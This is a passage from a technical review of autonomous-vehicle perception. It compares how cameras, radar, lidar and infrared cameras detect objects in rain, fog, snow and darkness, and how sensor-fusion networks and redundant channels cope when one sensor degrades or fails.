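*The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, Graz University of Technology, 2023) reports how precisely a production camera, a production radar and a 16-beam lidar located a vehicle. The team drove under an outdoor rain simulator 100 metres long and recorded 278 valid runs of seven manoeuvres, such as following a car or having one cut in. The table shows errors in sideways position. The first number in each cell is the width of the range containing the middle half of the errors, and the second is the number of outliers.

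| Sensor | Dry, day | Heavy rain, day | Dry, night | Moderate rain, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 15 cm; 140 | 24 cm; 162 | 14 cm; 217 | 17 cm; 265 |
| Radar | 33 cm; 113 | 36 cm; 135 | 32 cm; 102 | 33 cm; 196 |
| Lidar | 22 cm; 115 | 38 cm; 288 | 17 cm; 127 | 25 cm; 227 |

Heavy daytime rain degraded the lidar most. Only the camera got much worse in the dark, even though the track had good artificial lighting. The radar was the most consistent sensor but also the least precise. Its average error was about half a metre in the artificial rain and 1.46 metres over its full range, enough to place a distant car in the wrong lane.

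The last column matters most for redundancy because it shows three different sensors getting worse together in an ordinary combination of conditions. In moderate rain at night, each had between 1.7 and 2 times as many outliers as on a dry day. Darkness can't explain the radar's increase, and moderate rain by day had not raised its outlier count. More water may have collected on the radar's cover by then, or a few bad runs may account for the difference.

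(Differences of a centimetre or two in this study mean nothing. The lidar's average error on a dry day was 1.5 cm, but the reference system that supplied the true positions was itself accurate only to about 2.8 cm.)

Radar has two more weaknesses when used alone. Its beam is wide, so it can't separate objects that are close together. At the 1-degree resolution of the radar that Bijelic and colleagues used, echoes less than about a metre apart merge at 60 metres, and a pedestrian next to a parked car may be indistinguishable from the car. Radars also rely heavily on speed to separate objects, and a stopped truck has the same speed as the road, signs and bridges around it. In the tests by Sezgin and colleagues, all the stationary echoes fell into a single cluster, along with those from nearby raindrops.

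Bijelic and colleagues trained one detector per sensor using only clear-weather data, then tested each detector in bad weather. These are the detectors' scores for cars at moderate difficulty.

| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Gated infrared camera | 62.0% | 69.6% | 66.8% | 61.3% |
| Lidar | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
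| Radar | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| All four, combined just before the output | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| All four, weighted by entropy | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% |

Each column contains different scenes, so comparing scores down a column is safer than comparing them along a row. The camera scored higher in fog because those scenes had fewer vehicles, and fewer of them blocked one another from view. The radar's score can also mislead, because this radar measured no height. Its detector could hardly draw a box that fitted a car in the image, even when it had detected the car.

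In dense fog, the camera alone scored 78.3 percent, higher than the 68.5 percent scored by a network that combined it with three more sensors. The network had learned from clear-weather data to rely on the lidar, and it had no way to detect that the lidar was no longer reliable.

The entropy in the last row is a measure of how varied the values in a small patch of data are. The team divided each sensor's data into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and calculated

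entropy = - sum over values i of p(i) × log p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels in the patch with the value i. A patch of uniform grey has an entropy of zero, and a patch full of detail has a high one. The network turns each sensor's entropy into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor's features by them, so blank regions count for less. In training, the team also dropped whole sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, which taught the network to do without them before it had ever met fog. The weighting raised the dense-fog score from 77.3 to 81.5 percent compared with a similar network that lacked it. But entropy measures variety and not truth. A grainy night image is varied too.

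Newer imaging radars, often called 4D radars, measure height as well as range, direction and speed. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested several sensor combinations on K-Radar, a set of road recordings made with such a radar. The scores are for saloon cars as seen from above.

| Sensors and network | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar (CRN) | 39.9% | 66.3% | 40.0% | 32.4% | 40.4% |
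| Camera, lidar and radar (CRN) | 71.1% | 87.1% | 67.1% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Lidar and radar (L4DR) | 76.8% | 89.7% | 78.2% | 59.3% | 53.8% |
| L4DR with a camera added | 77.0% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 59.9% | 53.2% |
| L4DR with a camera and a reliability estimate | 82.0% | 93.9% | 82.6% | 63.0% | 60.4% |

Adding lidar to CRN raised the score by 31 points in normal weather, 21 in fog and only 9 in heavy snow. So the lidar still contributed a good deal in whatever fog K-Radar contains, which seems to contradict the collapse that Bijelic and colleagues measured. Both results may be right, since K-Radar's fog may have been thinner or its cars closer. (CRN also had to discard the radar's height data, which makes the camera-radar pair look worse than it might be.)

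Simply adding a camera to lidar and radar changed the score by less than a point in each of these columns. The camera raised the score by 4 to 7 points only when the network also estimated which parts of the image to trust.

K-Radar's scores cover only cars. For distant pedestrians, *SAMFusion* gives the most direct comparison because it changes the sensors while keeping the architecture the same.

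| Sensors | Pedestrians at 50–80 m, day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar | 28.6% | 20.8% |
| Gated camera, lidar | 26.9% | 22.1% |
| Camera, lidar, radar | 35.0% | 21.0% |
| Gated camera, lidar, radar | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| All four | 35.6% | 26.9% |

Adding radar to camera and lidar improved performance by 6.5 points during the day but by almost nothing at night. A plausible explanation is that radar detects an object but the camera is needed to identify it as a person, which it can't do in the dark.

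Simulated tests favour radar more strongly. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), where several vehicles share their data, a camera-lidar network fell to 33.0 percent in fog, while a camera-radar network that made special use of the radar's speed data reached 65.1 percent in the sparse fog scenes. Part of radar's advantage can come from how the simulation is built. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, adds fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data clean. That choice is consistent with the physics, but testing a detector on such data can't confirm that fog leaves radar unaffected, and the data don't include the effects of a wet radar cover.

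### Gated, thermal and short-wave infrared cameras

A gated camera lights the scene with a laser flash and opens its shutter after a chosen delay. With a delay of 200 nanoseconds, it starts collecting light reflected from 30 metres away, after the backscatter from nearer fog has arrived. The flash lets the camera work at night, and the delay keeps out much of the glow from fog. The light still has to cross the fog twice, so the camera loses signal as lidar does. Its images also have no colour.

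In tests by Bijelic and colleagues, the gated camera did worse than the ordinary one in every kind of weather, so it makes a poor replacement. It is more useful as an addition. Adding it to the other three sensors raised *SAMFusion*'s score for distant pedestrians by 5.9 points at night, but only 0.6 by day.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that people, animals and engines give off, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. It needs no light, and headlights don't dazzle it. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) cites an earlier project, AWARE, which found this band the best of those it compared for detecting pedestrians, cyclists and animals in degraded weather. Fog still reduces the contrast of a thermal image, because droplets absorb part of the radiation, but thermal cameras perform better in fog than ordinary cameras.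 A pedestrian is hard to distinguish from a wall or road that is at body temperature. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera needs a special window or has to be mounted outside, where it collects dirt.

Short-wave infrared cameras, which work mostly with reflected light just beyond the visible range, have a more modest record. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (Mehra, Riffard and colleagues, 2026) compared them with colour cameras on paired images from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy drives. The better of two detectors, trained separately for each camera, scored 43.7 percent on colour images and 36.5 percent on infrared images. The two cameras were about equal in snow.

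The team then searched roughly 100,000 image pairs for scenes in which infrared clearly helped, and kept 532. These scenes involved glare or water drops on the windscreen, low-contrast objects and distant vehicles. The result is encouraging because ordinary cameras perform poorly in all four conditions. But the researchers chose the scenes because infrared did better in them, so the 532 pairs can't be used to estimate how often infrared helps overall or how often it would mislead. The drives also had no fog category, where a second type of camera would be most useful.

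### Filling in the coverage table

These measurements can guide a preliminary choice of sensors. The table is for a car with camera, lidar and radar sensors, all clean unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Finds the object and its distance | Identifies the object | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night | Lidar, radar | Camera within the headlights, lidar nearby | Pedestrians beyond the headlights; a thermal or gated camera helps |
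| Low sun ahead | Lidar, radar | Lidar, by shape | Colour of a traffic light close to the sun |
| Dense fog | Radar; lidar and camera only nearby | Camera and lidar nearby | Pedestrians farther off; a thermal camera may help |
| Heavy rain | Radar if its cover sheds water, lidar at reduced range | Camera behind a wiper | Radar range when the cover is wet |
| Heavy snow | Radar in dry snow, lidar nearby | Camera and lidar nearby | Small or stationary objects farther off |
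| Slush on the front of the car | Possibly none | Possibly only a camera behind a wiper | Almost everything |

Radar partly fills the most serious gap, in fog, because it is the only sensor in the car that can detect an object at 90 metres when visibility is 50 metres. But if the software doesn't brake for unidentified stationary echoes, because so many come from signs and bridges, the car won't respond to a stopped truck until the camera or lidar detects it. In that case, the remedy for dense fog is a speed limit. Adding another type of sensor doesn't solve the problem of slush, which requires wipers, heaters, washers and keeping the sensors apart.

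### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla rejects this approach. It began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and announced in 2022 that it would drop ultrasonic sensors too. According to Electrek (2022), the company reasons that roads are designed for people who navigate by sight, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same, without radar data to "pollute" the system. Until May 2022, Tesla limited its steering assistance to 75 miles per hour in cars without radar.

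"Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in August 2025, in a post that Teslarati reproduced. He asked which one wins if those sensors disagree with the cameras, and said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

Adding sensors can make perception worse. In dense fog, the simplest four-sensor networks tested by Bijelic and colleagues did worse than the camera alone. Park and colleagues found that when snow, rain or fog completely blocked the camera, adding it to one lidar-radar network lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6 percent, and adding it to another lowered the score from 38.8 to 25.4 percent. A manufacturer that had only such networks and the coarse production radars of 2021 might reasonably have concluded that radar made perception worse.

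However, the same experiments suggest that the harm comes from how a network combines its sensors. The entropy-weighted network beat the camera by 3 points in dense fog and by 10 in clear weather, and the networks with a reliability estimate performed almost as well when the camera was blocked. Removing the radar ends the disagreement between sensors but doesn't correct the cameras' mistakes. If the cameras miss a truck in low sun, the car no longer has another sensor that could reveal the error.

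According to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, several engineers warned before Tesla removed radar that raindrops or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026, just after Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 to 11 pm, Musk named a low-light problem as the main obstacle to running later at night. The cars still had to learn to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

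Lambert takes this as an argument for lidar. Lidar does work in the dark, but whether it would detect a small animal depends on the spacing between its scan lines. One of the lidars that Bijelic and colleagues used has a spacing of 0.4 degrees, or 28 cm at 40 metres, so a kitten 15 cm tall could fit between two lines. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used has a spacing of 0.05 degrees, or 3.5 cm at the same distance, so about four lines would hit the kitten.

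Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, adds thermal cameras to those three. In a talk covered in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called cameras a very reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product, or for a car that only has to roughly match human drivers. But for a car that has to be much safer than people, he argued, "weak sensing" makes safety gains level off too early. Waymo processes the data from each type of sensor separately before fusing it, as redundant channels require.

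Dolgov also described a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar could identify a pedestrian while the cameras picked up almost nothing. The two sensors have different limits in dust, and the difference can matter for detecting pedestrians. Lidar may not work in every dust storm, though, because thick dust scatters laser light too, and a single example doesn't show how often lidar has this advantage.

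Measurements can settle some of this argument. Lidar still detects pedestrians in the dark, where a camera often fails, and radar detects a car in fog too thick for either lidar or a camera. Tesla's position that other sensors hold no information that cameras lose is therefore wrong for darkness and fog. But a badly designed network can waste or even reverse these advantages, so Musk is right to doubt that more sensors automatically make a car safer.

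Detection scores can't show whether cameras are good enough to drive on, because a camera-only car can slow down in fog or stay parked at night, and its safety depends on whether it does so in time. The two sides of the debate over camera-only driving are also partly answering different questions, since a system can match human drivers and still fall short of Waymo's standard.

Crash records would be better evidence, but Tesla has so far driven far fewer miles than Waymo without a human driver. Carscoops puts the totals at 380,000 miles for Tesla and 220 million for Waymo. Even if Tesla's cars had no serious crashes in that distance, the 95 percent upper limit on their serious crash rate would be one per 127,000 miles, while American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles per road death. The fleets also differ in software, cities and operating hours, so a difference in crash rates would not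 isolate the effect of the sensors.

A fairer test would use one fleet that carries every sensor. Engineers would train one perception system on the camera data alone and another on the data from all the sensors, putting the same effort into each. They would then count the road users each system misses in darkness, glare, rain and fog. Companies such as Waymo already have the recordings to do this.

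## Building fusion that survives the loss of one sensor

Even a car with well-chosen sensors can miss a truck that one of them detected, because the software that combines their data may need all of them at once. How much performance a fused system loses when one sensor fails depends on the stage at which it combines the data and on what inputs the network was trained to handle at that stage.

### Three places to combine the data

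Software can combine raw signals, learned features or finished detections. (The first two are both forms of early fusion.)

To combine raw signals, a program might project each lidar point into the camera image, attach the colour of the pixel it lands on, and pass the coloured points to one detector. This keeps all the detail of the points but discards every pixel where no point lands. If fog removes the lidar points on a pedestrian, the detector also loses the pedestrian's pixels, even if the camera image is clear.

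Features are the numbers that a network's inner layers calculate for each part of an image or point cloud, such as a high value where there is a wheel-like shape. In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own early layers, and a shared set of later layers combines the features from all the sensors. Many of the most accurate research detectors work this way.

Late fusion combines finished detections from each sensor. This keeps one sensor's bad data out of the other channels but makes the system somewhat less sensitive. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors each give a distant cyclist a confidence of 0.4, and each drops boxes below 0.5. The merging software never receives either box, whereas a network that fuses features might have combined the two weak signals and reported the cyclist.

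### One van's path through BEVFusion

Two teams independently published feature-level networks called BEVFusion in 2022. Both merge camera and lidar features on a map seen from above. Kumar and colleagues describe the steps for one of them, and a van parked 25 metres ahead would pass through it like this:

1. An image network turns each of the six camera images into a grid of features. The van covers a few cells of one grid.
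2. For each cell, the network estimates a probability for each of a series of distances. For a cell on the van it might give 20 percent to 24 metres, 70 percent to 25 and 10 percent to 26. It places a copy of the feature at each distance along the line of sight, multiplied by that probability.
3. The software adds up the features in each vertical column to make the camera's map. The van is now a smear, strongest at 25 metres.
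4. A second network sorts the lidar points into small blocks of space, calculates features for them and adds these up in the same way. On the lidar's map, the van is a sharp patch at 25 metres.
5. The software joins the maps, so that each square of ground has one long list of numbers, part from the camera and part from the lidar. Further layers read the whole list together.
6. One output layer marks the likely centre of each object, and others estimate its size, direction and speed.

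The camera and lidar data stay separate until step 5. From that step on, the camera's features have no independent path to the output.

A simplified version of step 5 shows why this matters. Let c and l be the strength of the camera and lidar evidence for the van, each from 0 to 1, and suppose the network reports a van when 0.3 c + 0.7 l exceeds 0.5. When both sensors give full-strength evidence, the sum is 1. Without the camera it is 0.7, and the network still detects the van. Without the lidar it is 0.3, and the network misses the van even though the camera's evidence is perfect. The real layers have millions of weights, but they are also fixed once training ends.

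### How fusion becomes a single point of failure

Many detectors first propose candidate positions for objects and then refine them. If only the lidar proposes candidates, a pedestrian who returns no lidar echoes is never proposed, so the camera cannot help during refinement. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, noted that such methods could produce no predictions when the lidar malfunctioned, and designed a camera stream that does not depend on lidar input. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that lidar faults greatly reduced the performance of TransFusion, a detector that takes its candidates from lidar and uses images only as auxiliary input.

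Some networks also use lidar to decide where the camera's features belong. A pixel u columns to the right of the image centre, at depth z, lies

x = u × z / f

metres to the right of the camera, where f is the focal length in pixels. Take a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, 200 pixels to the right of centre, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The correct position is 8 metres to the right. If the lidar's only echo in that direction comes from fog 10 metres away, the software places the pedestrian's features 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. The image was usable, but the lidar error has moved its evidence by about 30 metres.

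A network can also learn to depend on one sensor even when each sensor has its own path through the network. Lidar makes the training task easier, so the network gets little practice at using the camera alone. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision for BEVFusion of 66.9 percent with both sensors, 56.4 percent with lidar alone and 1.1 percent with cameras alone. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026), removing all the lidar data reduced the baseline networks' score to 0.0. A camera-only version of BEVFusion scores 35.6 percent, so the images held far more information than the fused network could use.

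Finally, perfect data from every sensor can still produce bad results if the software aligns them wrongly. At 50 metres, a camera that has turned by one degree puts an object 0.87 metres from where the lidar puts it. A clock error of 0.1 seconds displaces a car approaching at 30 metres per second by 3 metres. In the tests by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion kept 60 percent of its clean score under the most severe calibration error and 66 percent under the most severe timing error. (This is the combined score that Xie and colleagues also used.)

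*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports losses of 5 to 16 percentage points from sensor failures and calibration drift in the related task of labelling every lidar point and separating individual objects. Late fusion also needs alignment, because if two channels place the same car 3 metres apart, the merging software may treat it as two unconfirmed objects.

The failure of a shared computer or power supply can stop every input at once. *ModalPatch* (2026) fills short gaps by predicting the missing features from earlier frames, but the prediction can't include a pedestrian who steps into the road during the gap.

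### What blocking one sensor does to BEVFusion

Kumar and colleagues tested how unequally BEVFusion depends on its camera and lidar. They took a network trained on clean nuScenes data and ran it, without retraining, on the 6,019 validation frames with one sensor degraded at a time. They either blurred dirt-shaped patches of the camera images, as in the camera-only test described earlier, or deleted between 30 and 90 percent of the lidar points at random.

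| Average precision | Clean | Camera blurred | 90% of lidar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6% | 20.9% | |
| Lidar only | 64.7% | | 34.1% |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5% | 65.7% | 50.1% |

Blurring the images lowers the camera-only network's score by 41 percent, and deleting points lowers the lidar-only network's score by 47 percent, so the two kinds of damage are about equally severe for a single sensor. In the fused network, blurring lowers the score by 4 percent and deleting points lowers it by 27 percent. The fused network evidently gets most of its accuracy from the lidar.

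Any sensible fusion of the two sensors would suffer more from losing lidar than from losing a camera, because lidar measures distance directly and a three-dimensional box has to be in the right place. With 90 percent of the lidar points gone, the fused network still scored 50.1 percent, well above what the intact camera or the damaged lidar achieved alone. In one scene with this damage, the fused network detected an object straight away, while the lidar-only network missed it until five frames later, when the car was closer. At the dataset's two frames per second, that delay is 2.5 seconds, or 35 metres at 50 km/h.

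The defect appears when between 90 and 100 percent of the points are removed. The score falls from about 50 percent with a tenth of the points left to 1 percent or less with none. The size of the drop is approximate because the teams used different trained copies of the network, but an engineer who stops testing at 90 percent removal will miss the defect. A thinned point cloud probably still resembles the training data, but the network has never processed anything like an empty one.

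Random deletion is also a milder test than real fog, which removes mostly distant echoes and adds false ones nearby. BEVFusion normally merges ten successive lidar sweeps, so if Kumar and colleagues kept that setting, a tenth of the points is still about as many as in one full sweep.

### Training with missing sensors

The simplest remedy is to delete one sensor's data at random during training, a method called modality dropout. Zhang and colleagues apply it in three stages. They first train the camera path without lidar, so that it can detect objects by itself. Then they freeze the layers that process each sensor and train only the layers that combine their outputs. In this stage, half of the examples use both sensors, a quarter use only cameras and a quarter use only lidar. Finally, they fine-tune the whole network with the same mixture.

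Without lidar data, the score rose from 0.0 to as high as 34.7 percent, close to that of a dedicated camera network. Performance with both sensors also improved, by up to 1.4 points.

Essl and colleagues changed less of the network. Their version, SB-BEVFusion, passes either one sensor's map or the average of both maps through the same later layers. They trained it with each sensor alone and with both together, and compared it with BEVFusion and with UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors.

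| Average precision | Both sensors | Cameras only | Lidar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 20.0% | 64.5% |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 35.0% | 58.2% |

UniBEV performs best of the three without lidar, but scores 2.7 points lower than BEVFusion when both sensors work. *MambaFusion* (2026) used a dropout rate of 15 percent, and its network kept 85 percent of its average precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar. All of these results are far better than a drop to 1 percent, so there is little reason to train without dropout.

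Dropout prepares a network for missing data, but fog degrades data without removing them. In the most severe fog test by Essl and colleagues, BEVFusion scored 0.345 on the combined score and SB-BEVFusion 0.357, almost no improvement. With no camera images, SB-BEVFusion scored 0.696. The team labels the fog condition "camera fog". If that means the lidar data were clear, switching off the cameras would have nearly doubled the score. A network can easily learn to recognise an empty input, but it may process a foggy image like any other. Training therefore needs to include degraded data as well as missing data, and the network needs a way to give bad inputs less weight.

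### Weighting each sensor by estimated reliability

The entropy weighting of 2020 gave blank regions of the data less influence. RAF, the method of Park and colleagues, instead learns what an unreliable part of a camera image looks like. It adds a camera to an existing lidar-radar network in five steps:

1. The team labels each of the 58 K-Radar recordings by how much of the camera's view is blocked: 21 are clean, 28 mixed and 9 completely blocked.
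2. At each place where the lidar-radar network has features, the software finds the matching part of the image and calculates how similar the two sets of features are. Training pushes this similarity towards 1 in clean images and towards 0 in blocked ones.
3. In the mixed images, the similarity then tends to be high where the view is clear and low where snow or water covers the lens.
4. A small second network learns to predict the similarity from the image features alone. Its output, R, is a reliability between 0 and 1 for each part of the image.
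5. In the car, only this small network runs. The software multiplies the image features by 0.2 + 0.8 R, so a completely unreliable region keeps a fifth of its strength.

Weighting the sensors improved detection only when the network was trained with the labels. When it learned the weights from its detection errors alone, the score fell from 78.6 percent without weighting to 76.4 percent. With the labels, the score rose to 80.2 percent, and to 82.0 percent when step 2 also searched neighbouring pixels to allow for small calibration errors. An assessor should therefore not accept a claim that a network learns which sensor to trust without evidence.

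On clean images, RAF scored 80.4 percent, slightly below the 81.5 percent of a network that simply added the camera and trained everything together. But RAF checks only the camera's reliability, so it gives full weight to lidar data collected in thick fog.

*SAMFusion* combines lidar and radar features in a sum weighted by distance. The lidar weight is near 1 close to the car and falls towards 0 far away, and the radar weight is 1 minus the lidar weight. The network matches image pixels to lidar features using depth from the cameras instead of the lidar, and it draws candidate objects from lidar, radar and the gated camera. The tests used 12,997 annotated frames from the northern European recordings by Bijelic and colleagues. The table compares SAMFusion's scores for objects 50 to 80 metres away with the best score from four camera-lidar networks in each case.

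| Test recordings | Pedestrians, best rival | Pedestrians, SAMFusion | Cars, best rival | Cars, SAMFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 29.8% | 40.2% | 51.8% | 50.7% |
| Night | 23.2% | 27.1% | 49.8% | 44.4% |
| Fog | 17.1% | 34.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Snow | 25.8% | 41.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The score for distant pedestrians in fog doubled, while distant cars at night became harder to detect. (A detected pedestrian counts if the two boxes overlap by only 10 percent, so the scores say little about exact position.)

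Part of the gain comes from the extra sensors, since the rival methods had neither radar nor a gated camera. The way SAMFusion combines the data also matters, much more by day than at night. In its own tests with all four sensors, a basic version that took candidates from lidar and radar scored 29.5 percent for distant pedestrians by day and 23.0 percent at night, while the full design scored 40.2 and 27.1 percent. More sources of candidates do not always help, since adding the colour camera as a source lowered the night score from 26.9 to 22.8 percent.

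A weakness of the distance weight is that its curve is fixed after training and has no term for the weather. Fog can severely cut the lidar's range without changing f, so other parts of the network have to compensate.

### A separate expert for each kind of weather

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AW-MoE* that one set of weights can't suit every kind of weather. When they retrained the lidar-radar network L4DR on a single weather condition, it improved in that condition and got worse in others. AW-MoE therefore has seven versions of the later layers, called experts, one for each type of weather. A small classifier classifies the weather from the camera image and sends the lidar and radar features to the matching expert.

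Bad-weather recordings are scarce, so the team trained one expert on recordings from all weather conditions, then copied it seven times and specialised the copies. Skipping this step lowered the score in fog by 21 points on a strict measure that includes an object's height.

RAF and AW-MoE both have versions built on L4DR and tested on K-Radar, so they are unusually easy to compare. The scores are again for saloon cars seen from above.

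| Weather | L4DR | Change with RAF | Change with AW-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8% | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Overcast | 88.6% | -0.4 | +3.0 |
| Fog | 89.7% | +4.2 | +6.6 |
| Rain | 78.2% | +4.4 | +7.1 |
| Sleet | 59.3% | +3.7 | +15.7 |
| Light snow | 80.9% | +7.6 | +13.8 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8% | +6.6 | +12.6 |

AW-MoE gains more in every row and does no worse in normal weather. Some of the gain comes from extra training data, which the team made by flipping, rotating and rescaling scenes and by inserting cars from other scenes with the same weather. On the strict measure, its score in sleet fell from 46.2 to 43.3 percent. Both methods more than double the number of weights in the network. RAF processes 22 percent fewer frames per second than plain L4DR, and AW-MoE processes 11 percent fewer.

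AW-MoE also creates a new single point of failure, the classifier. It was right for 99 percent of the images, and its mistakes barely affect the average. But Lin and colleagues also tried a classifier that used the point cloud instead of the image. It recognised only 52 percent of the fog frames, and the detection score in fog fell from 96.3 to 22.9 percent. Plain L4DR, with no experts, scores 89.7 percent. Choosing the wrong expert in fog is therefore much worse than having no experts to choose from. (Overcast weather was harmless by comparison. The poor classifier recognised 12 percent of those frames, and the score hardly changed.)

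A camera fault can therefore disable a detector that otherwise uses no camera data. Mud on the lens could make the classifier choose the wrong expert even when the lidar and radar work perfectly. The 99 percent comes from a dataset with only 58 recordings, so an engineer should repeat the test with dirty lenses, at night and in weather that falls between two classes. Running the two most likely experts and combining their boxes raised the score in ambiguous weather slightly, from 79.1 to 79.9 percent.

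Real weather also includes types and severities that no expert has trained on. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained L4DR only on normal weather, rain and sleet. It scored 31.7 percent in heavy snow, against the 53.8 percent in the table. Its score in normal weather was also 8 points lower, so not all of the difference comes from the unfamiliar snow. Their remedy uses radar to reconstruct the lidar's features as they would appear in clear weather. It raised the heavy-snow score to 35.9 percent but more than doubled the processing time for every frame, from 30 to 71 milliseconds. They did not test AW-MoE, but a system with one expert per known condition has no obvious expert to use for an unknown condition.

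### Fallback detectors and reliability estimates

A fallback detector runs alongside the fused network and uses a single sensor to produce its own candidates and output. If the lidar fails, the car can switch to the camera detector, which scores 35.6 percent, instead of relying on the fused network, which then scores 1.1 percent. The camera path that Zhang and colleagues added is less independent because it shares its combining and output layers with the lidar path. A fallback uses computing power all the time because it has to be ready before a failure. The system also has to decide when to use it, which again requires an estimate of each sensor's reliability.

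Most of these estimates are calculated from the same data whose reliability they measure. RAF compares the camera with lidar and radar during training, but in the car it calculates R from the camera alone. Zhang and colleagues' network adjusts its use of lidar-guided image features based on the average and maximum of the lidar's own features. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting number is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. AW-MoE uses a different sensor, selecting the expert for lidar and radar from the camera image, but it has no check on the camera itself.

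Judging a sensor by its own data works only when the damage is visible in the data. Snow on a lens makes a blurred white patch that RAF can learn to recognise. But a lidar that receives no echoes beyond 30 metres because of fog may deliver much the same points as one facing an open field, and a dark image may show an empty road or a road with a pedestrian too dark to see. As with the truck below the winter sun, training cannot separate two situations that produce exactly the same data.

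The estimate therefore needs outside information, such as another sensor, earlier frames or a map that shows a building where the lidar detects nothing. RAF could keep running its comparison with lidar and radar in the car, but this would require more computing. Even then, a disagreement shows only that at least one sensor is wrong, and in heavy snow there may be too few lidar and radar echoes for the comparison. Designers should choose a reference that the same condition is unlikely to degrade, so in fog, radar is a better check on the lidar than a camera is.

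### One fused channel or two separate ones

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, by Jack Weast of Intel and its driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues for dividing a car's sensors into two channels, whereas the remedies so far try to repair a single one. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each must be able to drive the car safely alone, so that if mud covers a camera or metal plates on the road interfere with the radar, the other channel can take over.

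The paper counts a sensing error as a failure only if it matters for safety under a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS calculates, for example, how much distance a car needs to stop if the vehicle in front brakes. Missing an object a mile away doesn't count as a failure because it breaks none of these rules.

If two channels fail independently, each with probability p in an hour of driving, both fail in the same hour with probability p². Two such channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the paper's goal of 10 million. (The paper calls one failure in 100 million hours 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figure of one injury crash in 50,000 hours makes it 2,000 times.) Each channel can be tested separately, which is practical because a fleet of 100 cars could check a rate of one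 failure in 10,000 hours within months, whereas no fleet could check one in 100 million.

For truly independent channels, the estimate is even cautious, since two failures of a few seconds each will rarely overlap within the same hour. But the paper does not mention weather that affects both channels. Suppose 1 percent of driving hours are foggy, and 90 percent of each channel's failures happen in those hours. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 hours on average, but in fog its probability of failing is 0.009 per hour. Summing over the weather gives

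0.01 × 0.009² = 8.1 × 10^-7

joint failures per hour, plus a negligible amount from clear weather. That is one in 1.2 million hours, about 80 times as often as p² predicts and well short of the goal.

If one channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the pair must fail no more than once in 10 million, at most one in 1,000 of that channel's failures can coincide with a failure of the other. To show this with 95 percent confidence, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of the channel without a shared one. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the complete system directly against the goal. The saving in test time disappears unless they can provoke failures faster, for instance by testing mostly in fog and reweighting the results.

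Choosing the channels is also difficult because each has a sensor that depends on light. In fog, the second channel has to rely on its radar, and if its fusion network has learned to depend on the lidar, as BEVFusion has, both channels may fail together. Moving the lidar to the camera channel would leave radar alone in the other, and radar can't identify most objects well enough to drive. Radar and lidar also can't read a traffic light. For most cars, a realistic second channel can avoid a collision and stop, but can't finish the journey.

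Separate channels are still worth having. Bad lidar data cannot corrupt the features of a camera channel that never receives it, and engineers can test each channel separately and count the failures they share. The disadvantage is that separate channels cannot combine weak evidence from different sensors, as a fused network can. A car can have both advantages if it normally drives with a fused network but also lets separate channels trigger braking.

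### The final arbiter

Two channels need an arbiter, a component that turns their outputs into one command. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* says that one channel continues when the other is unavailable, but doesn't explain how the car detects this. A camera that has stopped working is easy to detect, but a camera channel that misses a truck is harder to catch because it gives the same output as it would for an empty road.

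One option is to let the arbiter choose the channel it considers healthier. Suppose that in fog the camera channel misses 10 percent of road users and the radar-lidar channel 0.5 percent, and that the arbiter picks the wrong channel 5 percent of the time. The car then misses

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 0.98%

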